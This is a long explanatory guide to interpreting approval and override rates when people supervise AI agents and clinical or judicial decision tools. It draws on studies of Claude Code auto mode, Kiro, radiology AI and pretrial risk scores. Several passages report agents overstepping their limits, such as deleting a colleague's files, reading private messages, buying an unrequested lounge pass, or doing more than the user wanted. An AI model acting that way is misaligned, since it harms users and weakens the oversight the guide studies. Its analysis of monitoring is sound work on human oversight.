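Reviewer A stops everything dangerous and Reviewer B stops nothing dangerous, yet their approval rates are identical. Let *q* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *s* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the person rejects. Then

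approval rate = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*) + *q* × (1 − *s*).

The catch rate affects only the last term, which is tiny because *q* is small. If 0.2% of requests are dangerous, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points. The rest depends on how many harmless requests the person turns down, perhaps because they would prefer a different command or have changed their mind about the task. Someone who made no mistakes would approve 99.8% of requests, so an approval rate of 97% is not suspiciously high in itself.

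Random sampling is a poor way to find dangerous approvals, as it is for other rare errors. A sample of 200 of B's 970 approvals has a 63% chance of missing both dangerous ones.

### What Claude Code and Kiro users approve

Real approval rates are close to the one in this example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Giri and Raina's *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (2026) reports that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample of command-line sessions.

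These rates cover only the actions that still produce a prompt. Kiro prompted for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls (single actions such as running a command or editing a file), so for every 1,000 tool calls, users saw about 158 prompts and rejected about 5. Users started 13.4% of Kiro sessions and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with prompts switched off. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had also written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

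Changing the settings can therefore change the approval rate even if people read just as carefully. If Reviewer A pre-approves 500 routine commands and still rejects the same 30 requests, A's approval rate falls from 97% to 94%. In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 7% of prompts at one time and 3% at another. The difference could mean that the agent proposed better commands, that different people were using it, or that people had become less attentive.

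Users treat plans very differently. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of those plans, so they evidently do not click "yes" on everything. But this rate does not show that people catch dangerous plans, because there are many more reasons to reject a plan than a command, and a user may simply want a different approach.

Plans also give the user more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format. Plans and before-and-after comparisons of a file are the most informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Some reports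 fall into both of the following groups. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

### Harmless requests or unread prompts

One explanation for a 97% approval rate is that nearly all requests deserve approval. Much of a coding agent's work consists of listing files, running tests and making edits that the user can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had a model classify about a million tool calls made through the company's API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

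The other explanation is that people have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, and Giri and Raina warn that constant prompts increase the risk of missing an unsafe action. Research on security warnings has found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation.

Both explanations can be true, and the first may help cause the second. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and co-authors in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. A safer agent could therefore make its users worse at noticing the dangerous requests it still makes.

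Approving without reading can also be reasonable. If 0.2% of requests are dangerous and a careful reading would catch 80% of those, then under the checking rule, a request is worth reading only if the damage it could do is more than 625 times as bad as the effort of reading it. A command that deletes customer records probably meets that condition, while one that edits a single file under version control probably doesn't. The approval rate doesn't show whether a user reads only the requests that could do that much damage or reads none at all.

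### Planting errors

A team can test whether people would stop a dangerous request by using planted errors, which are items it knows to be wrong or harmful and mixes in with ordinary ones without saying when. Because the team knows how many it planted, it can calculate a catch rate, which it can't do from ordinary logs.

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

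Suppose a ten-person team plants one dangerous-looking request per member each week. After four weeks it has planted 40, and members have caught 10. The catch rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. If members also stopped two real dangerous requests in that time, the best guess is that about eight arrived (2 ÷ 0.25 = 8) and six got through. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number that got through could be anywhere from 3 to 12. This assumes that the planted requests were as hard to recognise as the real ones.

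The team also needs the share of harmless requests that people reject, since rejecting everything would give a catch rate of 100%.

Planting test cases can itself make people more alert. In an experiment reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Students found more of these Ts when another 50 trials were mixed in, all with a T and followed by feedback. The added trials raised the overall share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that the benefit came more from Ts seeming more common than from the feedback. When there were two possible targets, people improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the added trials.

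A team that wants to measure ordinary attention should therefore plant few errors and accept an imprecise estimate. Planting more errors may sharpen attention, but perhaps only to errors like the planted ones, and the benefit may be small compared with the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases among the scans did not make screening more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

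### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran the largest test of this kind on permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

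The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% interval 11.6% to 15.8%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

From the overlaps that Anthropic reports, it is possible to fill in the whole table.

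| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed were evidently hard for people to recognise too, so a person clicking through prompts is a poor backup for it.

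The fall from 17% to 5% is probably at least partly habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who approve quickly without reading may be the ones who get through 50 prompts.

### How far the result applies

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and little reason to care what happened to the test environment. This may have made them less careful than they would be at work. They also knew less than a developer normally does about which commands were usual for the project. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

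Anthropic's other comparison uses sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

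This comparison avoids the problem of artificial projects, but both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ even when harm is equally common. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic gives no session counts that would rule this out. Auto mode was also optional then, so the people who chose it may have differed in skill or type of work. Harm in a manual session also does not always mean that someone approved a dangerous prompt, since a broad rule could have allowed the action without one.

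Independent evidence suggests that people approve things they should question, though it shows a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task and approved about 73% of all requests.

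Several differences could explain why 59.6% is so far above 13.6%. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were overreach, the prompts described each action in plain language, and participants had no other work to distract them. They had also just answered questions about what they would want an agent to do. Not all of the remaining approvals were failures of attention. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome even though nobody had asked for it. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68% of the overreach.

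People in Yan's study also did not appear to pay more attention when they saw fewer prompts. In another group, a model automatically allowed 8 harmless actions and left participants to decide on the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than people who saw all 18 prompts. A third group wrote rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who saw all 18 prompts. The cause of this difference is unclear, because some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended and participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Eighteen prompts are also too few to test the fatigue that comes from hundreds.

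The other objection to Anthropic's study is that the company was testing its own product, shortly before making auto mode the default. The choice of planted commands matters a great deal here. The harmful actions in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked like ordinary work but affected things outside what the task allowed. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up old files from an experiment, and the agent proposes to delete a colleague's files as well as the user's own.

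Claude Code's automated check approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%). The checks in two other products, Codex and Qwen Code, approved 93% and 80%. Claude Code's check also blocked 37% of permitted actions, so in this small sample it did not reliably distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones. Most of the out-of-scope actions broke rules that the request did not state. When the researchers added a sentence stating the rules, the three checks missed 8% to 26% of those actions and blocked fewer permitted ones.

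Catch rates of 89% for clearly dangerous commands and 46% for out-of-scope actions can therefore both be accurate for much the same kind of check. In Anthropic's earlier article, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than its user wanted, a catch rate between those two. Anthropic warns in the same article that the feature does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

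Anthropic's result is fairly strong evidence that people miss most dangerous commands when these are rare and the prompt shows only the command. It is weaker evidence about how many they miss on their own projects. A user may also recognise a colleague's files when an automated check does not, and a test that uses clearly dangerous commands cannot measure that ability.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

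A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it run and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy measured both approaches in Claude Code and compared newer users with more experienced ones.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

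A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping. The automatic-approval figures compare people with fewer than 50 sessions to those with about 750, while the lower interruption figure comes from people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users oversee the assistant, from approving each step to watching for problems. On that view, a rising approval rate doesn't necessarily mean less oversight. The Decoder, a news site, treated the increase in interruptions as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still leave about 91 of every 100 turns uninterrupted.

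Some of the increase could also occur without users becoming more vigilant. A user who sees no prompts cannot reject one, so interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent. Some interruptions will therefore replace rejections. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who disliked the tool or had a bad experience may have left.

The reasons for interrupting suggest that users mostly do it to steer Claude. In the same study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Interrupting for these reasons is useful, but it does not show that users would notice a dangerous command. Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and the damage is not instant. One of the 12 regular AI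 users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

### What users report about their own approvals

Two surveys asked people directly how carefully they approve requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

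Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Reading the finished code does not replace reading the approval prompts, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

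Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who take more risks with agents may also see more go wrong, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that awareness makes people careless.

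The survey is also relevant to Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users replace approval with other forms of oversight. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and found no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

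For their October study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

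Most people also said they paid more attention to riskier requests. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they looked harder at requests they did not expect. If that is accurate, people with a high approval rate could still be dividing their effort sensibly, by approving routine commands quickly and reading the rest carefully. Anthropic's testers do not seem to have done this, since they approved most of the planted commands even though these were clearly dangerous.

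Both surveys depend on people knowing how they behave, which they often don't. In a second study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left a hidden defect in its code. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it. They readily noticed when the agent's code visibly failed.

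Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools that learn from past decisions should not take repeated approvals as permission to stop asking, because someone who has approved the same kind of request fifty times may be tired or in a hurry.

### What to log beside approvals

An approval rate is more useful alongside records of what reviewers catch and what happens afterwards. Few teams keep these records. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, although 57.9% of Salerno's respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs. The table shows invented figures for these records for the two reviewers discussed earlier, who both approve 97% of requests.

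| Record | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Median time per decision | 6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Turns interrupted | 4% | 9% |
| Approved actions later reversed | 3 | 11 |

Twenty planted errors each are enough to tell A and B apart by catch rate, since the 95% intervals are 58% to 92% for A and 3% to 30% for B. Detecting smaller differences takes more planted errors, which may have to be spread over months so that they don't become common enough for people to start looking for them. The planted errors should include both obviously destructive commands and requests that are wrong only for the team's own projects, such as deleting a colleague's files. Each one should change only what the screen shows, so that approving it does nothing. Members should know that the team plants errors,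 but not when. The log should record how many prompts each person had answered before each planted error, to show whether attention fades.

Nobody can read and consider a long command in 0.8 seconds, so very fast approvals are good evidence that a prompt went unread. Slow approvals are weaker evidence that someone read the prompt, because the person may have been away from the screen. Spending more time also does not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each, while those who saw only 10 prompts spent about 12 seconds on each and blocked no more overreach. The share of approvals under one second is therefore more informative than the average time.

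B interrupts more than twice as often as A. This could mean that B supervises by watching the agent instead of reading its prompts, as Anthropic believes many experienced users do. To find out, the team has to log why B interrupted and whether the agent had already done something harmful. The team should also count interruptions per hour of the agent's work, since longer turns alone can raise the share of turns interrupted.

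**Later reversals** are approved actions that someone afterwards had to undo, for example by restoring a file. B's 11 reversals suggest that watching does not make up for the unread prompts, unless B does more experimental work. The count leaves out harm that nobody has noticed and harm that nobody can undo, such as the deletion of a database with no backup. The team needs to record irreversible incidents separately.

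The log should also include every action that ran without a prompt and the setting or rule that allowed it. Otherwise, B could turn on automatic approval for everything and not appear in the approval figures.

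## Reading override rates

An override rate is the share of recommendations or alerts that people reject or act against. It counts disagreements, so interpreting it requires knowing who was right. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and courts, where software has long made recommendations and professionals have made the final decisions.

### Two clinics that override 12%

Suppose an assistant gives each of two clinics 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right. Both clinics override 120.

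| | North clinic | South clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 90 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 60 | 30 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 50% | 75% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 96% |

The North clinic fixed 60 errors and made 60 new ones, so it would have been just as accurate if it had accepted all of the assistant's output. The South clinic fixed 90 errors and made 30 new ones.

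Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are right, *o* the override rate and *h* the share of overrides that are right. Each right override adds a correct decision and each wrong one removes a correct decision, so

final accuracy = *r* + *o* × (2*h* − 1).

The break-even point is *h* = ½. Above it, overrides raise accuracy, and below it they lower accuracy.

Getting half of all overrides right is hard when the assistant is usually right. If the North clinic had picked its 120 overrides at random, only 12 would have been right. Its staff got 60 right, five times as many, but the 60 they got wrong cancelled out the gain.

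The break-even point moves when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose ignoring a justified drug warning does 20 times as much harm as obeying a needless one. Overrides then break even when *h* = (1 − *h*) × 20, so about 95% of them have to be right. When a question has more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so a team should compare the number of errors that overrides fix with the number they introduce.

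### Medication alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug. Most of the alerts researchers have studied came from fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs to avoid, not AI that learns from data. Studies of these alerts show what an override rate can leave out, but they are poor evidence of how often doctors override today's AI.

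Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then read patients' charts and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Two of the studies show that the override rate can be very misleading. Doctors in intensive care overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers found 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In the other study, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, but reviewers found only 85 of the 289 overrides they checked (29.4%) appropriate. The study with the lower override rate thus had a much smaller share of appropriate overrides, though the two studies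 covered different kinds of alerts and patients.

Reviewers could also judge an override appropriate even if the alert had correctly identified a risk, because they often accepted reasons such as "will monitor" or "patient has already tolerated this combination". Even when most overrides are appropriate, the rest may be harmful. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm, and all five found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

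Most of this research examined only the alerts that doctors rejected. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes a review that also covered alerts they followed. The review sampled 200 overridden alerts and 182 others for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 that doctors did not override, the other 154 were irrelevant. A lower override rate for these drugs in that hospital would mostly have meant that doctors followed more irrelevant alerts.

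### Clinicians who disagree with AI

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans while a US hospital system introduced an AI that flags likely pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). Radiologists disagreed with 16% of the AI's positive findings and 3% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. After years of use, some radiologists still rejected about half of the positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

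The fall in radiologists' override rate from 30% to 12% could mean that they learned when the AI was right, or that they stopped questioning it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. Death rates barely changed after the AI was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are a very indirect measure of whether the overrides were right.

Smaller studies with a known right answer can show whether the person or the AI was right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 ear images alone, then again three months later with advice from an AI that was right on 95 of them. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and rejected it in 104, and after rejecting it they were right only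 33 times (31.7%). The published totals imply that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of those 104 cases, so accepting its answer in all of them would have produced at least 31 more correct diagnoses.

Experience affected the results. The table compares them with those in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore that counted how often the reader or the AI was right when they disagreed about a mammogram.

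| Reader | Ear images: right after rejecting the AI | Mammograms: right when disagreeing with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Professors or consultants | 11 of 26 (42%) | 145 of 319 (45%) |
| Senior residents | 14 of 30 (47%) | 142 of 380 (37%) |
| Junior residents | 8 of 48 (17%) | 278 of 838 (33%) |

Every group was below half. In the ear study, the samples for professors and senior residents are too small to rule out break-even, but the sample for junior residents is large enough to do so. The study probably also overstated the AI's accuracy, because it used only images on which two specialists had agreed, and the AI came from the same hospital as the images. Some apparent rejections may have been unrelated to the advice. In 33 readings, a clinician first gave the same correct diagnosis as the AI, then changed to a wrong one three months later.

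Results can also depend on the direction of the disagreement. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with radiologists who were free to consult it. In 1,143 cases the AI was right 1,075 times and the radiologists 1,067 times. They disagreed 144 times, so the radiologists must have been right in 68 of the disagreements, or 47%, which is close to break-even. The reported errors allow us to split that figure by the direction of the disagreement.

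| Disagreement | Cases | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| AI saw a fracture, radiologist did not | 88 | 31 (35%) |
| Radiologist saw a fracture, AI did not | 56 | 37 (66%) |

Radiologists were usually right when they saw a fracture that the AI had not reported, but usually wrong when they dismissed one that it had. A hospital could therefore ask for a second look only when a radiologist dismisses a fracture that the AI reported. These disagreements were not necessarily overrides, since nobody recorded whether the radiologist had looked at the AI's result. The totals also imply that the AI and the radiologists never made the same mistake, which is possible but surprising.

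Overrides are right much more often where the AI is weak. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle. Five or more radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 (88%). A radiologist working alone would probably be right less often than this majority.

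Whether the same behaviour is useful or harmful can depend on how good the assistant is. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians short invented cases with AI recommendations, and more than half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants rejected 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations and 112 of the 680 right ones. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. About 77% of the rejections were right, well above break-even.

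Suppose the same people reject wrong and right recommendations at the same rates, but 900 of every 1,000 recommendations are right. They would reject 50 wrong ones and about 148 right ones. Only a quarter of their overrides would be right, and the overrides would lower final accuracy from 90% to 80%. So when a team replaces its assistant with a better one, some habits of overriding will probably become harmful, even if nobody's judgement has got worse.

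### Judges and pretrial risk scores

In some US courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a risk score based on details such as age and criminal record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The score came with a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. In a trial of a similar tool elsewhere, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026).

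A judge may override a score because they think it is wrong about a defendant, or because they prefer to release more people. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new crime.

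By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10%, about six judges, did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a court that released the same share of defendants at random, though the margin of error is wide. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and in similar kinds of cases. They seem to have made better use of information that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the weaker judges were also swayed by an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been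 arrested for a serious violent crime.

Override rates can be more informative when combined with data on outcomes. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse hires. The researchers could learn this only by finding out how the hires turned out.

The results hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent offences or weighted offences by their cost to society, to allow for judges with aims other than a low misconduct rate, such as preventing violence. A more serious limitation is that these judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn anything the score had missed, so the study is weak evidence about professionals who examine a patient or know a client well.

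### Outcomes that nobody sees

These overrides are hard to grade because some of the outcomes are missing. When a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation, the court finds out whether that was a mistake. But when a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released. When Angelova and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using the best and worst possible assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

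Their solution depends on the court assigning judges to cases almost at random. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants whom the score recommends releasing. The lenient judge releases all of them, and 140 commit misconduct. The strict judge releases 880, and 130 of those commit misconduct. Because assignment was almost random, about 140 of the strict judge's defendants would also have committed misconduct if all had been released. Detaining 120 people therefore prevented about 10 cases of misconduct, so about 110 of the 120 overrides were wrong.

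With groups this small, luck could shift the 10 by about 30 in either direction, so the method needs far more cases. Few judges release everyone, so Angelova and colleagues plotted misconduct against release rates for all 62 judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everybody. Among the defendants judges did release, 15.9% committed misconduct, so detention does not seem to have removed the riskiest people, though the difference is within the margin of error.

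In medicine, too, an override rate can leave it unclear whether the overrides were right. In a German breast-screening programme, an AI warned radiologists when they had read a mammogram as normal but it rated the scan highly suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that radiologists saw this warning 2,233 times. They accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected it the other 1,156 times. Those rejections may have missed cancers or spared women needless tests, and Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out.

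Follow-up can be ambiguous too. In the embolism study, only 3.8% of patients scanned with AI had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of the later scans that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Missing outcomes also make some mistakes more visible than others. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone they released was dangerous, but never learns that someone they detained was harmless. Employers and banks get similarly one-sided feedback when they reject applicants. If a wrong decision does little harm and can be reversed, a team can follow the assistant in a small random sample of the cases where someone wanted to override it, and see what happens. Otherwise it can assign cases to staff at random, as the court did,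 or ask a second person to decide the same case independently.

### Auditing overrides

An audit starts with the reason for each override, which the user should record when overriding. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose five kinds of override, based on their work at the healthcare company Altitude. The examples below are theirs, and the last column adapts their advice to an audit.

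| Kind of override | Example | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient mentions not taking a medicine, which the chart doesn't show | Give the assistant that information |
| Judgement | A doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Grade who was right |
| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient today | Leave it out of the accuracy figures |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Tell the assistant about the rule |
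| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient elsewhere | Offer training or support |

Singh and colleagues have not yet published a test of these categories, and users will not always choose the true category. Few people will select "I don't know how to do this", so a team may have to infer it from one person's repeated overrides of the same advice. People also skip the question. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of medication alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. The hospitals' inpatient system produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered, so it is understandable that staff skipped the question. A team will get better reasons if it asks for them less often and offers a short menu with space for a comment.

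Next, the team draws a random sample of overrides and another of acceptances. Reviewing only overrides could make a clinic look better than it is. If a clinic rejected only the ten most obvious errors, all its overrides would be right, but it would accept the other 90 errors and reach only 91% accuracy. In the earlier example, 40 of the 880 recommendations that the North clinic accepted are wrong, compared with 10 of the 880 that the South clinic accepted. A sample of 200 acceptances from each would contain about nine errors for North and two for South.

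Graders should not know what the user decided, just as when estimating the error rate. They can judge the case from the original evidence, or compare the two answers unlabeled and in random order. A grader who knows which answer came from a colleague may favor it. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an AI and the radiologists' reports differed on 546 of 650 scans, and a specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two. The AI may have been that poor, but the result is convincing only if the specialist did not know which reading came from the AI. Graders should also use only what was known at the time, because a bad outcome can make a sensible override look foolish.

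The last step is to split the results by user, type of case and direction of disagreement, as the fracture figures show. Results for individual users can be too imprecise to rely on. If 8 of a person's 12 overrides were right, the 95% interval runs from 39% to 86%, which includes break-even. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found most individual estimates too imprecise to assess a particular judge reliably. It is usually safer to look for a type of case in which many people's overrides go wrong.

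If most overrides of one kind are right, the assistant lacks information or has a fault that its developer should fix. If most are wrong, the team can show users the graded cases or require a second opinion before such an override. Where real errors are rare, planted errors, described in the previous section, can supplement the audit.

### Targets for the override rate

A target for the override rate does most harm where people's judgement is best. Managers may be tempted to set one because the rate is easy to measure. Suppose they want no more than 5% of recommendations overridden, so that staff make full use of the assistant. The South clinic would have to cut its overrides from 120 to 50. Dropping overrides at random would lower its accuracy from 96% to 92.5%, and even keeping only correct ones would lower it to 95%. The North clinic could drop overrides at random to meet the target without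 losing accuracy.

A low target for override rates also rewards people who have stopped thinking. Singh and colleagues describe an inexperienced clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. This looks like agreement but involves no judgement, and the clinician would still score well against the target. The fall from 30% to 12% in the embolism study would also count as a success, whether radiologists had learned from the AI or stopped checking it.

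A minimum override rate, perhaps meant to prove that humans are still in control, can be even worse. If the South clinic had to override 20% of recommendations, its staff would have to override another 80, but only 10 of the 880 they now accept are wrong. Choosing the 80 at random would correct about one error and introduce about 79, cutting accuracy to 88%, which is lower than if the clinic accepted every recommendation.

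Developers can make a similar mistake if they train an assistant to avoid overrides. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary-care doctors reject a sound recommendation for a drug because they are unsure how to start patients on it. A system that treats every rejection as a sign of bad advice would stop recommending the drug. The override rate would fall, but patients would lose a treatment that could have helped them.

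## Responding to a visible error and rebuilding reliance

No matter how well a team sets its rules, the assistant will eventually make a mistake that everybody notices. Users then have to decide how much less to rely on it, and for how long.

### How far one error should move reliance

Suppose an assistant has been right on 90 of 100 graded cases and gets the next one wrong. Its record is now 90 of 101, or 89%. If the error is of a familiar kind, the team already expected mistakes like it and has almost no reason to change anything.

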